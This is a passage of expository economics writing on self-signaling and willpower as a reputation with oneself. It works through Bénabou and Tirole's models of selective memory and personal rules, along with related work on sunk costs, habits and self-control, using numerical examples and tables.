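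The two models differ most clearly when a person has no later choices to make. In Bodner and Prelec's model, a dying man could still make a generous gift for the pleasure of thinking himself generous. In the other model, a smoker cares about his self-image only because it affects whether he keeps trying to quit, so he would have no reason to protect it on the last day of his life.

Bénabou and Tirole chose the motivational account for a methodological reason. If people enjoy certain beliefs about themselves, a theorist has to specify which ones, since one person wants to be compassionate and another wants to be a ruthless businessman. The theorist also has to specify the shape of the taste, because a person will avoid information about herself if each improvement in self-image is worth less than the one before, and seek it out if each is worth more. Without independent evidence about these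 tastes, a theorist could fit them to almost any behavior. The motivational account is easier to specify, but it leaves out the possibility that people care about who they are even when nothing else depends on it.

### Suppressing bad news and investing in an identity

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole apply the motivational account to ability. A student must decide whether to take on a project that costs effort c now and pays V later if it succeeds. She thinks it will succeed with probability θ, which measures her confidence. Because of present bias she counts all later payoffs at a fraction β of their value, on top of an ordinary discount factor δ. She does the work only if

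θ > c/(βδV).

Her earlier slice, for whom both the effort and the payoff lie in the future, wants her to work whenever θ > c/(δV). If c is 2, V is 10, β is 1/2 and δ is 1, she works when her confidence is above 0.4, but her earlier slice wants her to work when it is above 0.2.

Now suppose her true chance of success is either 0.3 or 0.9, with equal probability. If she doesn't know which, her confidence is 0.6 and she works. If she learns that it is 0.3, she gives up. Her earlier slice would have valued the attempt at 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so it prefers her not to find out. But if the lower possibility were 0.1, the attempt would be worth −1, and the earlier slice would want her to know. Bénabou and Tirole describe this as a trade-off between maintaining confidence and avoiding overconfidence.

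Some people create obstacles for themselves. In experiments, subjects with fragile self-confidence chose to take performance-impairing drugs before an intelligence test. If they did badly, they could blame the drugs and learn nothing about their intelligence.

Often the student has already received the bad news. In the model, she can raise or lower the probability of remembering it later, though this takes effort. She can do so without being able to erase memories at will, by rereading the praise and avoiding whatever reminds her of the criticism, as a researcher with a hostile referee report looks for reasons to think the referee has poor taste.

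Jean-Paul Sartre objected to the idea of self-deception because the deceiver would have to know and not know the same thing. Bénabou and Tirole answer that one time-slice receives the bad news, and a different one decides whether to work without knowing that news.

Their *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011) keeps the forgetful time-slices but also gives people a direct stake in their self-image. A person has built up a stock A of something, such as a faith, a friendship or a career, and its eventual worth depends on how much she values it, v. She no longer has reliable access to v and infers it from her past actions. While she waits, she enjoys or dreads what is to come, and this feeling is worth

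s × E[v | past actions] × A,

where s is the strength of such feelings. Because her estimate of v is multiplied by A, good news about her values is worth more to her the more she has already invested. Raising the estimate by one unit is worth five times as much if A is 10 as if it is 2. Someone who has given up a job and a city for a church has more reason than a new member to make a further sacrifice that confirms her faith, and each sacrifice adds to the stock. The same logic can account for taboos on thoughts. A person may refuse even to consider what price would make her betray a friend, because she would later remember having considered it.

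### Inference without conflict among slices

In these models an earlier slice wants to influence what a later one believes, but people can also learn from their past actions without this conflict. Hirshleifer and Welch (2002), in *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, study a person or firm that remembers what it did but not its reasons. They find that forgetting makes the person or firm more likely to continue old policies in a stable environment, which they call inertia, and can make it less likely to continue them in a volatile one, which they call impulsiveness.

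A made-up example shows how both can happen. A manager is choosing between suppliers A and B. Each report she receives favors the better supplier with probability 2/3. She gets two reports, follows them if they agree, and tosses a coin if they conflict. A year later she remembers choosing A but not which supplier each report favored, and a new report favors B.

If she remembered the old reports, she would stay with A when both had favored it and switch when they had conflicted. But she remembers only that she chose A, and given that choice, the probability that A is the better supplier is 2/3. The new report is equally strong evidence for B, so she has no reason to switch and stays with A whether or not the old reports conflicted.

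Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the better supplier has changed during the year. Her old choice now makes it only 63% likely that A is better. The new report outweighs that evidence, so she switches in both cases. If she had remembered the old reports, she would have stayed with A when both favored it, because together they would still have outweighed the new one.

People also rely on past choices when the reasons for them are still available. In *Deeper Habits*, Khaw and Zorrilla (2018) had subjects decide whether to buy or decline individual assets. Switching cost nothing, and subjects always had the information they needed to make the best decision, but their choices still depended on what they had chosen before. Khaw and Zorrilla show that models of habit cannot explain this pattern and argue that subjects were avoiding the effort of thinking the decision through again. Repeating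 a past choice is therefore weak evidence that someone has forgotten the reasons for it.

Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, use forgotten reasons to explain why people take sunk costs into account. An investor estimates that a project will be worth X and learns that starting it costs c₁. If she starts it, she later learns that finishing it costs c₂. With a full memory she should finish whenever c₂ is at most X, however much she has already spent. But suppose she remembers c₁ and has forgotten X. She would have paid a high starting cost only for a promising project, so she should finish if

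c₂ ≤ E[X | she was willing to start at c₁].

The more she spent, the higher this estimate is, and the more willing she should be to continue. Baliga and Ely call this the Concorde effect, after the supersonic jet that Britain and France kept funding when they knew it would be unprofitable. One of their examples is a PhD student who has no record of why he enrolled but knows he has put in five years. A new chief executive who inherits a predecessor's plans is in a similar position.

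The opposite effect is also possible. If a project that was expensive to start is likely to be expensive to run, a high c₁ is bad news about X. The investor may then be less willing to continue after spending a lot. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect.

Both slices of the investor want the highest profit. Baliga and Ely prove that under the best plan neither gains by changing its own decision, and they contrast this with the absentminded driver. The result depends on each slice being able to change only its own decision. An investor who sees that a project is unusually valuable would like to tell her later slice to finish it even at a high cost, just as the woman with the test result wanted to remember the words "take L" in the evening.

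To test the theory, Baliga and Ely recruited 100 MBA students. Each project was worth 7 or 12, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to finish, all with equal probability. Students saw two numbers, with the project's true value highlighted, and decided whether to start. They did this for 20 projects before returning to the ones they had started. They then saw the starting cost and the same two numbers without the highlighting, so they had to rely on memory for the value unless the two numbers were the same.

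The interesting case is a project that costs 10 to finish. A project worth 7 isn't worth starting for 6, because at best it breaks even. A student who has paid 6 can therefore infer that the value is 12 and should finish. A student who has paid only 1 can infer nothing, expects a value of 9.5, and should stop. This is how often students finished:

| | Started for 1 | Started for 6 |
|---|---|---|
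| Both numbers were 12 | 90% | 58% |
| The numbers differed | 34% | 43% |

In the second row, students were slightly more likely (9 points) to finish the projects that had cost more to start, as the theory predicts, but the difference is not statistically significant. In the first row, where they had nothing to infer and should always have finished, they were much less likely to finish the more expensive projects. Baliga and Ely treat this as a background bias and subtract it, which gives a highly significant memory effect of 41 points. The subtraction is valid only if the bias is equally strong when students have forgotten the value.

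Baliga and Ely also looked only at students who always finished when they knew the value was 12. When the numbers differed, these students finished 21 of 44 expensive projects and 25 of 78 cheap ones, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people use sunk costs to recover forgotten reasons, but many students clearly did not reason as the theory requires. Baliga and Ely suggest that the background bias is a rule of thumb learned in settings where high early costs usually mean high later ones.

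### Discounting an act done for the signal

Self-signaling seems to undermine itself. Someone who knows she gave to charity in order to feel generous shouldn't take the gift as proof of generosity.

The usual reply is that she should discount the gift as evidence that she is generous, but may still have a reason to give. Suppose half of people are generous and give gladly, while the others suffer a net loss of 4 units of utility from giving. Suppose also, in Bodner and Prelec's model, that the value of believing oneself generous rises in proportion to one's confidence, from 0 units for someone sure she is not generous to 10 for someone sure she is.

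If people took their gifts at face value, the ungenerous would give up 4 to gain 10. Everyone would give and feel certain of their generosity, and half would be wrong. Bodner and Prelec allow for people who judge themselves this way, but also for people who take their own motives into account. Someone who considers her motives knows that she would have given whether or not she was generous, so after giving she still puts the probability that she is generous at 1/2, which is worth 5 to her. If she takes refusing as a sure sign that she is ungenerous, refusing would leave her with 0. An ungenerous person therefore still gives up 4 to avoid losing 5, even though she learns nothing about herself from the gift.

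If the net cost is 6, the ungenerous can't all give, because the resulting self-image would be worth only 5. In equilibrium they give two-thirds of the time. A gift then raises the probability of being generous from 1/2 to 0.6, and that belief is worth 6, which equals the cost of giving. The average belief is still 1/2, because a Bayesian's beliefs cannot be too favorable on average. Self-signaling in this example therefore costs the ungenerous something without improving the average self-image.

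Suppressing bad news can do more good if beliefs affect later choices. The student whose chance of success is either 0.3 or 0.9 may know that she always suppresses bad news. If she remembers none, she can't tell whether she received none or forgot it. Her confidence is then 0.6, which is still above the 0.4 she needs to work, so suppression gets her to work even though she knows she does it.

However, she can no longer fully enjoy good news, because her confidence is only 0.6 even when her chance of success is 0.9. If bad news came nine times out of ten, an empty memory would leave her confidence at 0.36, and she would give up even when the news had been good. Bénabou and Tirole note that this kind of positive thinking can be self-defeating and that people may pursue it anyway.

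The reply assumes that people know how selective their memory is. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, mostly assume the opposite, that people update as if the experiences they remember were the only ones they had. They think this fits experimental and real-world evidence. A student who updated this way would suppress the bad news and then believe her chance of success was 0.9. Bénabou and Tirole say their results need only some awareness of the bias. The objection is therefore weakest against people who don't notice that their memory is selective, but they also have the least accurate self-image.

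### Evidence and cause

Choosing an action for what it signals can look like confusing evidence with cause, even if the action remains good evidence when chosen for that reason. *A Response to Prelec* discusses a Calvinist tempted by a single sin, a former smoker tempted by a single cigarette, and a nation that could drop a scheme for orphans to invest in something more beneficial, such as roadworks. In each case the consequences favor the act, but what it would reveal about the agent counts against it.

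The Calvinist believes that God has already decided whom to save and that the saved tend to live virtuously. If he abstains in order to be saved, he is confused, since nothing he does now can change the decision. Someone who hears that people with healthy hearts tolerate cold well, and keeps a hand in cold water to make a healthy heart more likely, is confused in the same way. But the Calvinist may abstain because he wants to feel confident of his salvation, and his conduct does affect how he feels. Abstaining for this reason isn't confused, but it works only if abstaining is still evidence that he is saved once he allows for his wish for reassurance. It is evidence if the saved find it easier to resist than the damned do, but not if both would resist equally often for the sake of comfort.

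Citizens can learn from the nation's choice even if no one has forgotten anything, because they never fully knew one another's values. If seeing the orphans lose their funding would make citizens trust their institutions less, that loss of trust is a consequence of the decision and counts against it.

The smoker's case is closest to Bénabou and Tirole's theory. One cigarette will barely affect his health, and smoking it would tell him little now because he already knows how strongly he wants it. Tomorrow he will remember that he smoked but not exactly how he felt, and he may decide that he is hopeless and buy a pack. He can refuse the cigarette to prevent this even if he follows causal decision theory and so considers only what his actions cause. He would have less reason to refuse if he were sure to remember tomorrow that he had smoked to celebrate a friend's wedding and had felt no craving,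 because the cigarette would then be no evidence of a weak will.

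## A model of willpower as a reputation with oneself

A smoker may refuse a cigarette because of what he would conclude about himself tomorrow if he smoked it. He is then protecting his reputation with a later time-slice of himself. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole work out when that reputation matters enough to stop him from smoking. Their model has two periods, such as Saturday and Sunday. Each has a morning and an afternoon, so the smoker consists of four time-slices.

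### Two mornings and two afternoons

Each morning he decides whether to test his willpower. If he smokes from the start, he gets a payoff of a. If he tries to abstain, a craving comes in the afternoon. He can then persevere, which reduces his payoff by c but brings a later benefit B, or give up, which avoids that reduction but brings a smaller later benefit b.

Suppose a is 10, b is 12, B is 16 and c is 3. Judged in advance, a day of smoking is worth 10, a failed attempt to abstain is worth 12, and a successful one is worth 16 − 3 = 13. Failing is better than not trying because he smokes less. On Saturday he multiplies Sunday's payoffs by δ = 0.9.

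Present bias distorts both of the day's choices. In the morning he counts everything except the immediate pleasure of smoking at a fraction γ of its value. If γ is 0.8, smoking now seems as good as a later benefit of 10/0.8 = 12.5. In the afternoon he counts later benefits at a fraction β, which measures his strength of will. If he is strong-willed, β is 0.8 and the craving seems as bad as a later loss of 3/0.8 = 3.75. If he is weak-willed, β is 0.6 and it seems as bad as a later loss of 3/0.6 = 5. Persevering gains him 16 − 12 = 4, so a strong-willed slice perseveres without further reason, while a weak-willed one needs an extra incentive worth at least 1.

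His β is the same on both days, but he discovers it only while the craving lasts and cannot recall it the next morning. Until he feels a craving, he has only his self-reputation ρ, the probability he assigns to being strong-willed. On Sunday he can revise ρ based on what he remembers doing on Saturday. If he gave up, he remembers the lapse with probability λ. Otherwise he remembers no lapse, just as if he had persevered.

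### The confidence he needs to try again

The model is easiest to solve backwards. On Sunday afternoon there is no later slice to impress, so he perseveres if he is strong-willed and gives up if he is weak-willed. On Sunday morning he therefore expects 13ρ + 12(1 − ρ) = 12 + ρ from trying. Smoking at once seems worth 12.5, so he tries only if ρ is at least 1/2. In general, the self-reputation he needs is the ρ* that solves

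ρ*(B − c) + (1 − ρ*)b = a/γ.

From a day away, Saturday's slices value smoking on Sunday morning at only 10, less than even a failed attempt, so they want him to try, whatever his type. They cannot make him try, but they can influence what he believes about himself. If γ were 1, he would always try on Sunday, and Saturday's slices would gain nothing from a good reputation.

This motive also depends on a failed attempt being better than none. If failure were worse, a weak-willed slice would want its successor to know the truth, as the student's earlier slice did when her chance of success was only 0.1. Bénabou and Tirole add that the motive can exist even then, if a person who is weak-willed today may be strong-willed tomorrow.

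### The least memory that can deter a lapse

On Saturday afternoon, a weak-willed slice knows its type. If it gives up and Sunday's slice remembers, Sunday's slice will conclude that the agent is weak-willed, because a strong-willed slice would have persevered. Sunday's slice will then expect 12 from trying and will smoke at once for 12.5.

Let p be the probability that he tries on Sunday if he remembers no lapse. By persevering on Saturday, the weak-willed slice raises the chance of an attempt on Sunday by λp. The attempt is worth 12 − 10 = 2 more than smoking, or 1.8 after discounting. The slice therefore perseveres only if

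1.8 × λp ≥ 1.

Since p cannot exceed 1, it never perseveres if λ is below 5/9. With the payoffs left general, λ must be at least

[c/β − (B − b)] / [δ(b − a)],

where β is the weak type's value. The top line is the extra incentive the slice needs, and the bottom line is the most it can lose through a damaged reputation.

This cutoff is a minimum quality of monitoring. If an employee gains $100 by shirking and the employer can dock at most $180, the employer has to catch more than five shirkers in nine. The smoker's later slice can also impose only a limited punishment, since the worst it can do is give up on Sunday. The weaker the will, the better the monitoring has to be, and the effect is large. If the weak type's β were 0.7, a recall probability of 0.16 would be enough. If it were 0.5, the earlier slice would need an extra incentive of 2 but could lose at most 1.8, so even a perfect memory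 would not stop it.

### Why a weak-willed slice resists only some of the time

Suppose first that he never forgets a lapse, so λ is 1. If he starts the weekend with ρ = 0.6, a weak-willed slice always perseveres on Saturday. Both types then behave alike, so Sunday's slice learns nothing, keeps ρ at 0.6, and tries.

This no longer works if his self-reputation starts at 0.4. If a weak-willed slice always persevered, a clean record would leave his self-reputation at 0.4, which is too low for him to try on Sunday, so the slice would gain nothing by persevering. Always giving up doesn't work either, because a clean record would then prove that he was strong-willed, and he would be sure to try on Sunday. A weak-willed slice could then gain 1.8 by making an effort that falls short by only 1.

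In equilibrium, therefore, the weak-willed slice perseveres with a probability q, between 0 and 1, at which a clean record raises ρ to exactly 1/2. Sunday's slice is then indifferent between trying and not trying, and it tries with probability 5/9, which makes the weak-willed slice indifferent as well. Each slice does the best it can given what the others do, and draws correct inferences from what it remembers.

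Now suppose he sometimes forgets a lapse. This makes lapsing safer, and it also makes a clean record less encouraging. Someone who remembers no lapse may be strong-willed, may be weak-willed and have persevered, or may have given up and forgotten. By Bayes' rule, his self-reputation after a clean record is

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)[q + (1 − λ)(1 − q)]),

where ρ is his self-reputation on Saturday and the last term covers forgotten lapses. If λ fell from 1 to 0.8 while q stayed at 2/3, the result would be about 0.48 instead of 0.5, and he would stop trying on Sunday. To keep a clean record worth having, weak-willed slices must persevere less often.

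The table follows 300 smokers who all start at 0.4. Of these, 120 are strong-willed and 180 are weak-willed. The middle columns show what the weak-willed smokers do on Saturday.

| Recall λ | Persevere | Lapse and remember | Lapse and forget | Chance of trying on Sunday after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 0 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 105 | 60 | 15 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 93% |

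The weak-willed smokers persevere with probability 2/3, 7/12 and 4/9 respectively. In every row, 240 smokers have a clean record, and half of them are strong-willed. As λ falls towards 5/9, the probability of persevering falls towards 2/5, and it drops to zero once λ is below 5/9.

The last column rises as memory gets worse because it takes a larger expected loss to deter a lapse that he may well forget. Sunday's slice is indifferent in both cases, so it has no reason of its own to choose 93% over 56%. The equilibrium requires these percentages, and that is their only basis, so they are the least convincing part of the model as psychology.

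Bénabou and Tirole prove as their Proposition 1 that when recall is above the cutoff, the model has only one equilibrium of the following form. A weak-willed slice facing the craving on Saturday always perseveres if his self-reputation is at least ρ*. It perseveres some of the time if his self-reputation is between ρ* and a lower limit,

(1 − λ)ρ* / (1 − λρ*),

and never does so at or below that limit. The limit is 0 with perfect recall, 1/6 at λ = 0.8 and 2/7 at λ = 0.6. Below it, a clean record can't lift him to 1/2 even if weak-willed slices always give up, because too many of them forget. Someone who starts at 0.25 with λ = 0.6, for example, can reach only 0.45.

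The proof assumes that remembering a lapse never raises the agent's opinion of himself and that remembering no lapse never lowers it. With perfect recall, this assumption rules out an equilibrium in which both types give up because the agent would take perseverance as a sign of weakness.

He also has to decide on Saturday morning whether to try at all. With perfect recall and a self-reputation ρ below 1/2, he perseveres with probability 2ρ, split equally between the strong and weak types. Trying is then worth 12 + 2ρ on Saturday, against 12.5 for smoking. The chance to build the confidence he needs for Sunday adds 2.5ρ, so trying is better if ρ is above 1/9. He is therefore willing to try on Saturday with far less confidence than he needs on Sunday, when there is no later slice to benefit. The Saturday threshold rises to 1/6 with recall of 0.8 and to 2/7 with recall of 0.6.

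### Confidence and outside control

In the model, confidence produces the behavior that seems to justify it. Suppose three smokers with perfect recall are all weak-willed and differ only in their self-reputation. The smoker with a starting self-reputation of 0.2 perseveres on Saturday a quarter of the time, the one at 0.4 two-thirds of the time, and the one at 0.5 always. The last has more to lose because he will try again on Sunday as long as he learns nothing bad about himself.

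If someone else makes him persevere on Saturday, he knows that he had no choice, so his self-reputation doesn't change. If it started at 0.4, he smokes on Sunday morning. If he had been left to himself on Saturday, with perfect recall, he would have had a 4/9 chance of trying on Sunday. Bénabou and Tirole have in mind strict parents or a society with rigid norms, with Saturday standing for childhood and Sunday for adulthood.

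Whether control leaves him better off depends on his initial confidence. The comparison uses payoffs as he would judge them before the weekend, free of temptation:

| Initial self-reputation | Free on Saturday | Controlled on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.4 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| 0.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 |

If his self-reputation is 0.1, he would not have tried on his own, so control gives him a good Saturday. At 0.4, control makes him lose more on Sunday than he gains on Saturday. At 0.6, he would have persevered anyway. With these payoffs, control helps him if his self-reputation is below 2/9 and harms him if it is between 2/9 and 1/2.

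Outside control also increases the demand for it. On Sunday morning, the smoker at 0.4 expects 12.4 from trying alone, so he prefers to smoke. If someone offered to make him persevere, he would expect 13 and accept. If he knows on Saturday that someone will control him on Sunday, he has no reputation to protect, so if he is weak-willed, he gives up at the first craving.

The argument covers one cost of a strict upbringing and leaves out other effects. In the model, β is fixed, so a child can't form a habit or get better at resisting through practice. If being made to persevere strengthened the will itself, control could help even those in the middle range.

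### Better recall can leave him worse off

Bénabou and Tirole show that perfect recall of lapses is always better for him in advance than no recall. They do not settle whether each improvement in between helps, and in their slides on the paper they call perfect recall optimal. The example gives a more complicated answer:

| Recall λ | Initial self-reputation 0.4 | Initial self-reputation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
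| 0 | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 23.0 | 21.3 |
| 0.6 | 23.3 | 24.3 |
| 0.8 | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| 1 | 22.8 | 24.3 |

At 0.4, he does better with a recall probability of 0.6 than with perfect memory. Better recall makes him persevere more often on Saturday, but it also makes him less willing to try on Sunday after a clean record, and the second effect is larger. This result depends on the finely balanced probabilities of the mixed equilibrium, so it would be unwise to rely on it much.

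The dip in the right-hand column has a simpler cause. With a recall probability of 0.5, the threat of remembering a lapse is too weak to stop a weak-willed slice from giving up, but half the time he will remember it and then not try on Sunday. He foresees this on Saturday morning and smokes at once to keep his confidence for Sunday. With no recall he could safely try on both days, so monitoring below the minimum needed for deterrence can be worse than none. A footnote by Bénabou and Tirole states that better recall always helps someone who starts above the threshold, because it only makes deterrence more likely. This overlooks the harm of remembering a lapse that the threat of recall failed to prevent.

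### Why not punish lapses instead?

A person can also keep a rule by threatening himself. Suppose the smoker remembers everything, faces an endless series of days and knows that he is weak-willed, so he has nothing to learn about himself. He resolves to abstain every day and, if he ever lapses, to smoke all through the next day before returning to the rule. The punishment for a lapse is then a loss of 0.9 × (13 − 10) = 2.7, which more than makes up the missing 1, so he keeps the rule.

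Personal rules work this way in *Poverty and Self-Control* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2013), which models saving by someone who cannot borrow freely. In the worst punishment for breaking a rule, the saver overspends for one period and then returns to the best path available. Someone with few assets cannot threaten himself with much, so for moderate degrees of present bias he runs down his savings whatever rule he adopts, while a richer person can keep saving.

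Bénabou and Tirole give two reasons for not taking this approach. The first is that such games have infinitely many equilibria. The smoker could equally well smoke every morning forever, because each slice would expect the next to smoke and would have no reason to abstain. The second is that the slices would agree to forgive a lapse. On the morning after one, carrying out the punishment seems worth 12.5, while returning to the rule at once is worth 13. The slice that is supposed to punish would therefore prefer not to, and a slice that foresees this can lapse without being punished.

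In the reputation model, Sunday's slice smokes after a remembered lapse because it expects to fail, not to punish anyone, so forgiveness does not help. The reputation model also works over a single weekend, whereas the punishment rule breaks down if there is a known last day. A smoker who knows he is weak-willed will smoke on the last day whatever he did earlier, so he has nothing to lose by smoking the day before, and so on back to the first day. Bernheim and colleagues point out that game theorists have several ways around this, such as assuming that slices ignore very small gains.

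The argument from forgiveness is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that a slice can cancel a punishment already due. The psychologist George Ainslie, whose account of personal rules both sides build on, discusses a man who has resolved to shine his shoes before breakfast. The man may change the rule, but not just before he is due to shine them, because that would be hard to tell from breaking it. The *Supplement to "Poverty and Self-Control"* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2015) generalizes this into the principle that a person may revise his rule only for later periods. The smoker's one-day punishment passes this test, because by the following day he is back on the best path and has nothing left to revise.

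The two sides also disagree about what Ainslie meant. Bénabou and Tirole take him to mean that people treat a lapse as evidence of what they will do later. Bernheim and colleagues think he often describes a deliberate arrangement. In one of his examples, a person goes to bed early every night because he will stay up late for ten nights if he fails once. He knows his own preferences throughout, so he has nothing to infer about them from a late night.

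Slices can still sustain some cooperation even if they may forgive at once. *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (Nozawa, 2015) explains a strict test that Narayana Kocherlakota proposed in 1996. A strategy passes only if it is worth the same to the current slice whatever happened before, since otherwise a slice facing a worse continuation would switch to a better one. The one-day punishment fails because it leaves the slice that carries it out half a unit worse off.

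*Organizational Equilibrium with Capital* (Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull, 2018) extends this idea to a person who builds up savings. Any slice may ignore the past and restart the plan, and the first slice must have no reason to wait for a later one to start it. Suppose capital's share of output is one half, and each slice has a discount factor of 0.9 per period and also halves the value of everything after the present. Slices that ignored history would save 29% of output. Under the plan, the saving rate starts at 35% and rises towards 43%, just short of the 45% that the first slice would impose on later ones if it could.

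Each slice follows the plan because overspending would send the process back to its first step, and the overspender would lose the higher saving that would have followed. The next slice has no reason to forgive the overspending, because starting again is worth as much to it as carrying on, setting aside the effect of the capital it inherits. Bassetto and colleagues compare the gradual rise in saving to earning a reputation, although nobody in the model is uncertain about anyone's type.

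Bénabou and Tirole's best point is that a lapse in their model changes something real, the person's beliefs about himself. A lapse can also change his cravings. In *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025), past use of a drug adds to a stock that increases the craving, as in Becker and Murphy's theory. The user can adopt a threshold for this stock. Every later slice keeps consumption low if the stock is below the threshold, but later slices slide into heavy use and stay there if it is above. Dong argues that permanent relapse fits addiction better than the brief binges in Bernheim and colleagues' model. Forced abstinence could distinguish Dong's explanation from Bénabou and Tirole's, since it can bring the stock back below the threshold but teaches a user little about his willpower.

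The reputation model has a single equilibrium partly because it is so small. Bénabou and Tirole find up to three when costs vary from day to day. Ali (2011) notes in *Learning Self-Control* that, in longer models of present bias, uncertainty about one's own self-control makes the problem of multiple equilibria worse because it adds a motive for self-signaling. Neither of the two original objections therefore rules out enforcement by punishment. Punishment requires only that later slices remember what the agent did, and it works even if they remember why, whereas reputation also requires them to forget how strong his will was.

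### How much self-knowledge the model assumes

The model assumes that the smoker, though unsure of his own willpower, knows a great deal about it. He knows that β is either 0.8 or 0.6, that it never changes, how likely each value is, and how often he forgets lapses. To interpret a clean record, he must also know that a weak-willed version of himself would have persevered exactly two-thirds of the time. Ariel Rubinstein, coauthor of the driver paradox, objected in 2005 to models of this general kind. Ali quotes him as calling an agent who foresees all his future selves and reaches an equilibrium with them "super-rational".

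Suppose Sunday's slice instead follows a crude rule, smoking if it remembers a lapse and trying otherwise. A weak-willed slice that expects this will persevere whenever 1.8λ is at least 1, so the cutoff for λ is still 5/9. But it will now persevere every time, even if he started at 0.4. The minimum quality of monitoring therefore doesn't depend on subtle inference, although the probabilities of 2/3, 7/12 and 4/9 do.

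The assumption that willpower is fixed matters more. If β could change overnight, he could infer less about Sunday from a lapse on Saturday, and if Sunday's β were independent of Saturday's, he would have no reputation to protect.

In the model, he also has only one day to learn. Ali studies someone who learns about his self-control over an unlimited number of days but can observe it only when he leaves himself free to fail. Suppose exercising has a benefit of 0.7 and a daily cost spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each morning he can commit himself to exercising, which is worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on average, or wait and decide once he knows the cost. If he waits, he exercises 63% of the time with good self-control and 28% of the time with poor self-control. Waiting is worth 0.24 on average in the first case and 0.16 in the second. If he cares only about the current day, he waits as long as he thinks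 it at least slightly more likely than not that his self-control is good.

Suppose he starts with 60% confidence and skips the first day. His confidence falls to 44%, so he commits himself from then on and learns nothing more. Someone with good self-control has a 37% chance of ending up this way after a single day. Ali shows that a more patient person experiments for longer but may still stop too soon. The smoker who starts at 0.1 has a similar problem, since he never tests his will and so won't find out whether it is strong.

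The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because someone who overestimates his self-control leaves himself free to fail and sees the results. Ali describes an exception, in which the person is also unsure how hard exercise usually is and never finds out. He can't tell whether he skips so many days because his will is weak or because exercise is usually hard, so he may go on overestimating his self-control forever.

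## Forgotten motives, excuses and written records

Someone who keeps skipping the gym may not know whether to blame a weak will or hard circumstances. The smoker in the two-day model didn't face this question, because his craving always had a strength of 3. Bénabou and Tirole also study a version in which the craving varies, so a strong craving may excuse a lapse he remembers on Sunday.

### Easy days and hard days

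Suppose that three days in four are easy and the fourth is hard. Resisting the craving lowers his payoff by 3 on an easy day, as before, and by 6 on a hard one. The other payoffs are still 10 for a day of smoking, 12 for a failed attempt to abstain, and 16 for a successful one before subtracting for the craving. On a hard day he should give up the attempt even by his own calm judgment, since persevering is worth only 10 and giving up is worth 12.

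The smoker now remembers every lapse, so the recall probability λ is 1, but he may forget the circumstances. If Saturday was easy, Sunday's slice remembers this with probability ν, the attribution reliability, and otherwise can't tell the day from a hard one. It never mistakes a hard Saturday for an easy one. A genuine excuse is therefore always available, and after an easy Saturday a false one is available with probability 1 − ν. Bénabou and Tirole focus on a smoker who is already trying to abstain on Saturday, perhaps because there were no cigarettes in the house that morning.

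His behavior can then follow four basic patterns:

| Pattern | Strong-willed, easy day | Strong-willed, hard day | Weak-willed, easy day | Weak-willed, hard day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Perseveres | Gives up | Gives up | Gives up |
| Flexible | Perseveres | Gives up | Perseveres | Gives up |
| Exceptionless | Perseveres | Perseveres | Perseveres | Gives up |
| Compulsive | Perseveres | Perseveres | Gives up | Gives up |

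A rule without exceptions gets the weak-willed smoker through easy days, but it also makes the strong-willed smoker resist on hard days when he would do better to smoke.

On Sunday afternoon his reputation no longer matters, so he follows the impulsive pattern. On Sunday morning he expects an attempt to be worth 12.75 if he is strong-willed and 12 if he is weak-willed. Smoking at once seems worth 12.5, so he makes the attempt only if his self-reputation is at least 2/3. This threshold is higher than the 1/2 that applied when every day was easy, because a strong will does not help him on hard days.

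### When he remembers the circumstances

Suppose first that ν is 1 and he starts with a self-reputation of 0.8. He can then sustain the flexible rule. Both types give up on a hard Saturday, and Sunday's slice remembers that the day was hard, so it learns nothing about his will. It keeps its confidence of 0.8 and tries again.

On an easy Saturday a strong-willed slice would persevere, so Sunday's slice would take a lapse as proof of weakness and smoke. A weak-willed Saturday slice would lose 1.8 if Sunday's slice smoked, as in the one-cost model, and it needs an extra incentive of only 1 to persevere, so it resists on easy days.

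The rule can survive some unreliability. The *Technical Appendix for "Willpower and Personal Rules"* by Bénabou and Tirole derives the condition for intermediate values of ν. With these payoffs, a smoker who starts above 2/3 can sustain the flexible rule if ν is at least 5/9. In the one-cost model, 5/9 is also the lowest recall probability that could deter a lapse, because an excuse protects a weak-willed slice as effectively as forgetting does.

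### How easy excuses weaken the weak-willed

At the other extreme, ν is 0 and he can always tell himself that Saturday may have been hard. Among 100 smokers who start with a self-reputation of 0.8, 80 are strong-willed and 20 are weak-willed. If they all followed the flexible rule, 20 strong-willed and 5 weak-willed smokers would lapse, all on hard days. Since 80% of those who lapsed would be strong-willed, a lapse would not lower anyone's self-reputation. But then a weak-willed slice could lapse on an easy day too and its successor would still try again, so the flexible rule breaks down.

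In equilibrium, the weak-willed persevere on two-thirds of easy days. They then account for 10 lapses, 5 on hard days and 5 on easy ones, and the strong-willed account for 20. A lapse now lowers self-reputation to exactly 2/3, so Sunday's slice is willing to smoke some of the time, which gives the weak-willed a reason to resist.

If the smokers start with a 0.9 probability of being strong-willed, even this partial restraint disappears. Of 400 smokers, 360 are strong-willed and lapse only on hard days, while the 40 weak-willed always lapse. Of the 130 who lapse, 90 (69%) are strong-willed. That share is high enough for Sunday's slice to try again, so the weak-willed lose nothing by lapsing.

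The table gives the probability that a weak-willed smoker perseveres on an easy Saturday:

| Initial self-reputation | Circumstances remembered (ν = 1) | Any excuse plausible (ν = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0% |

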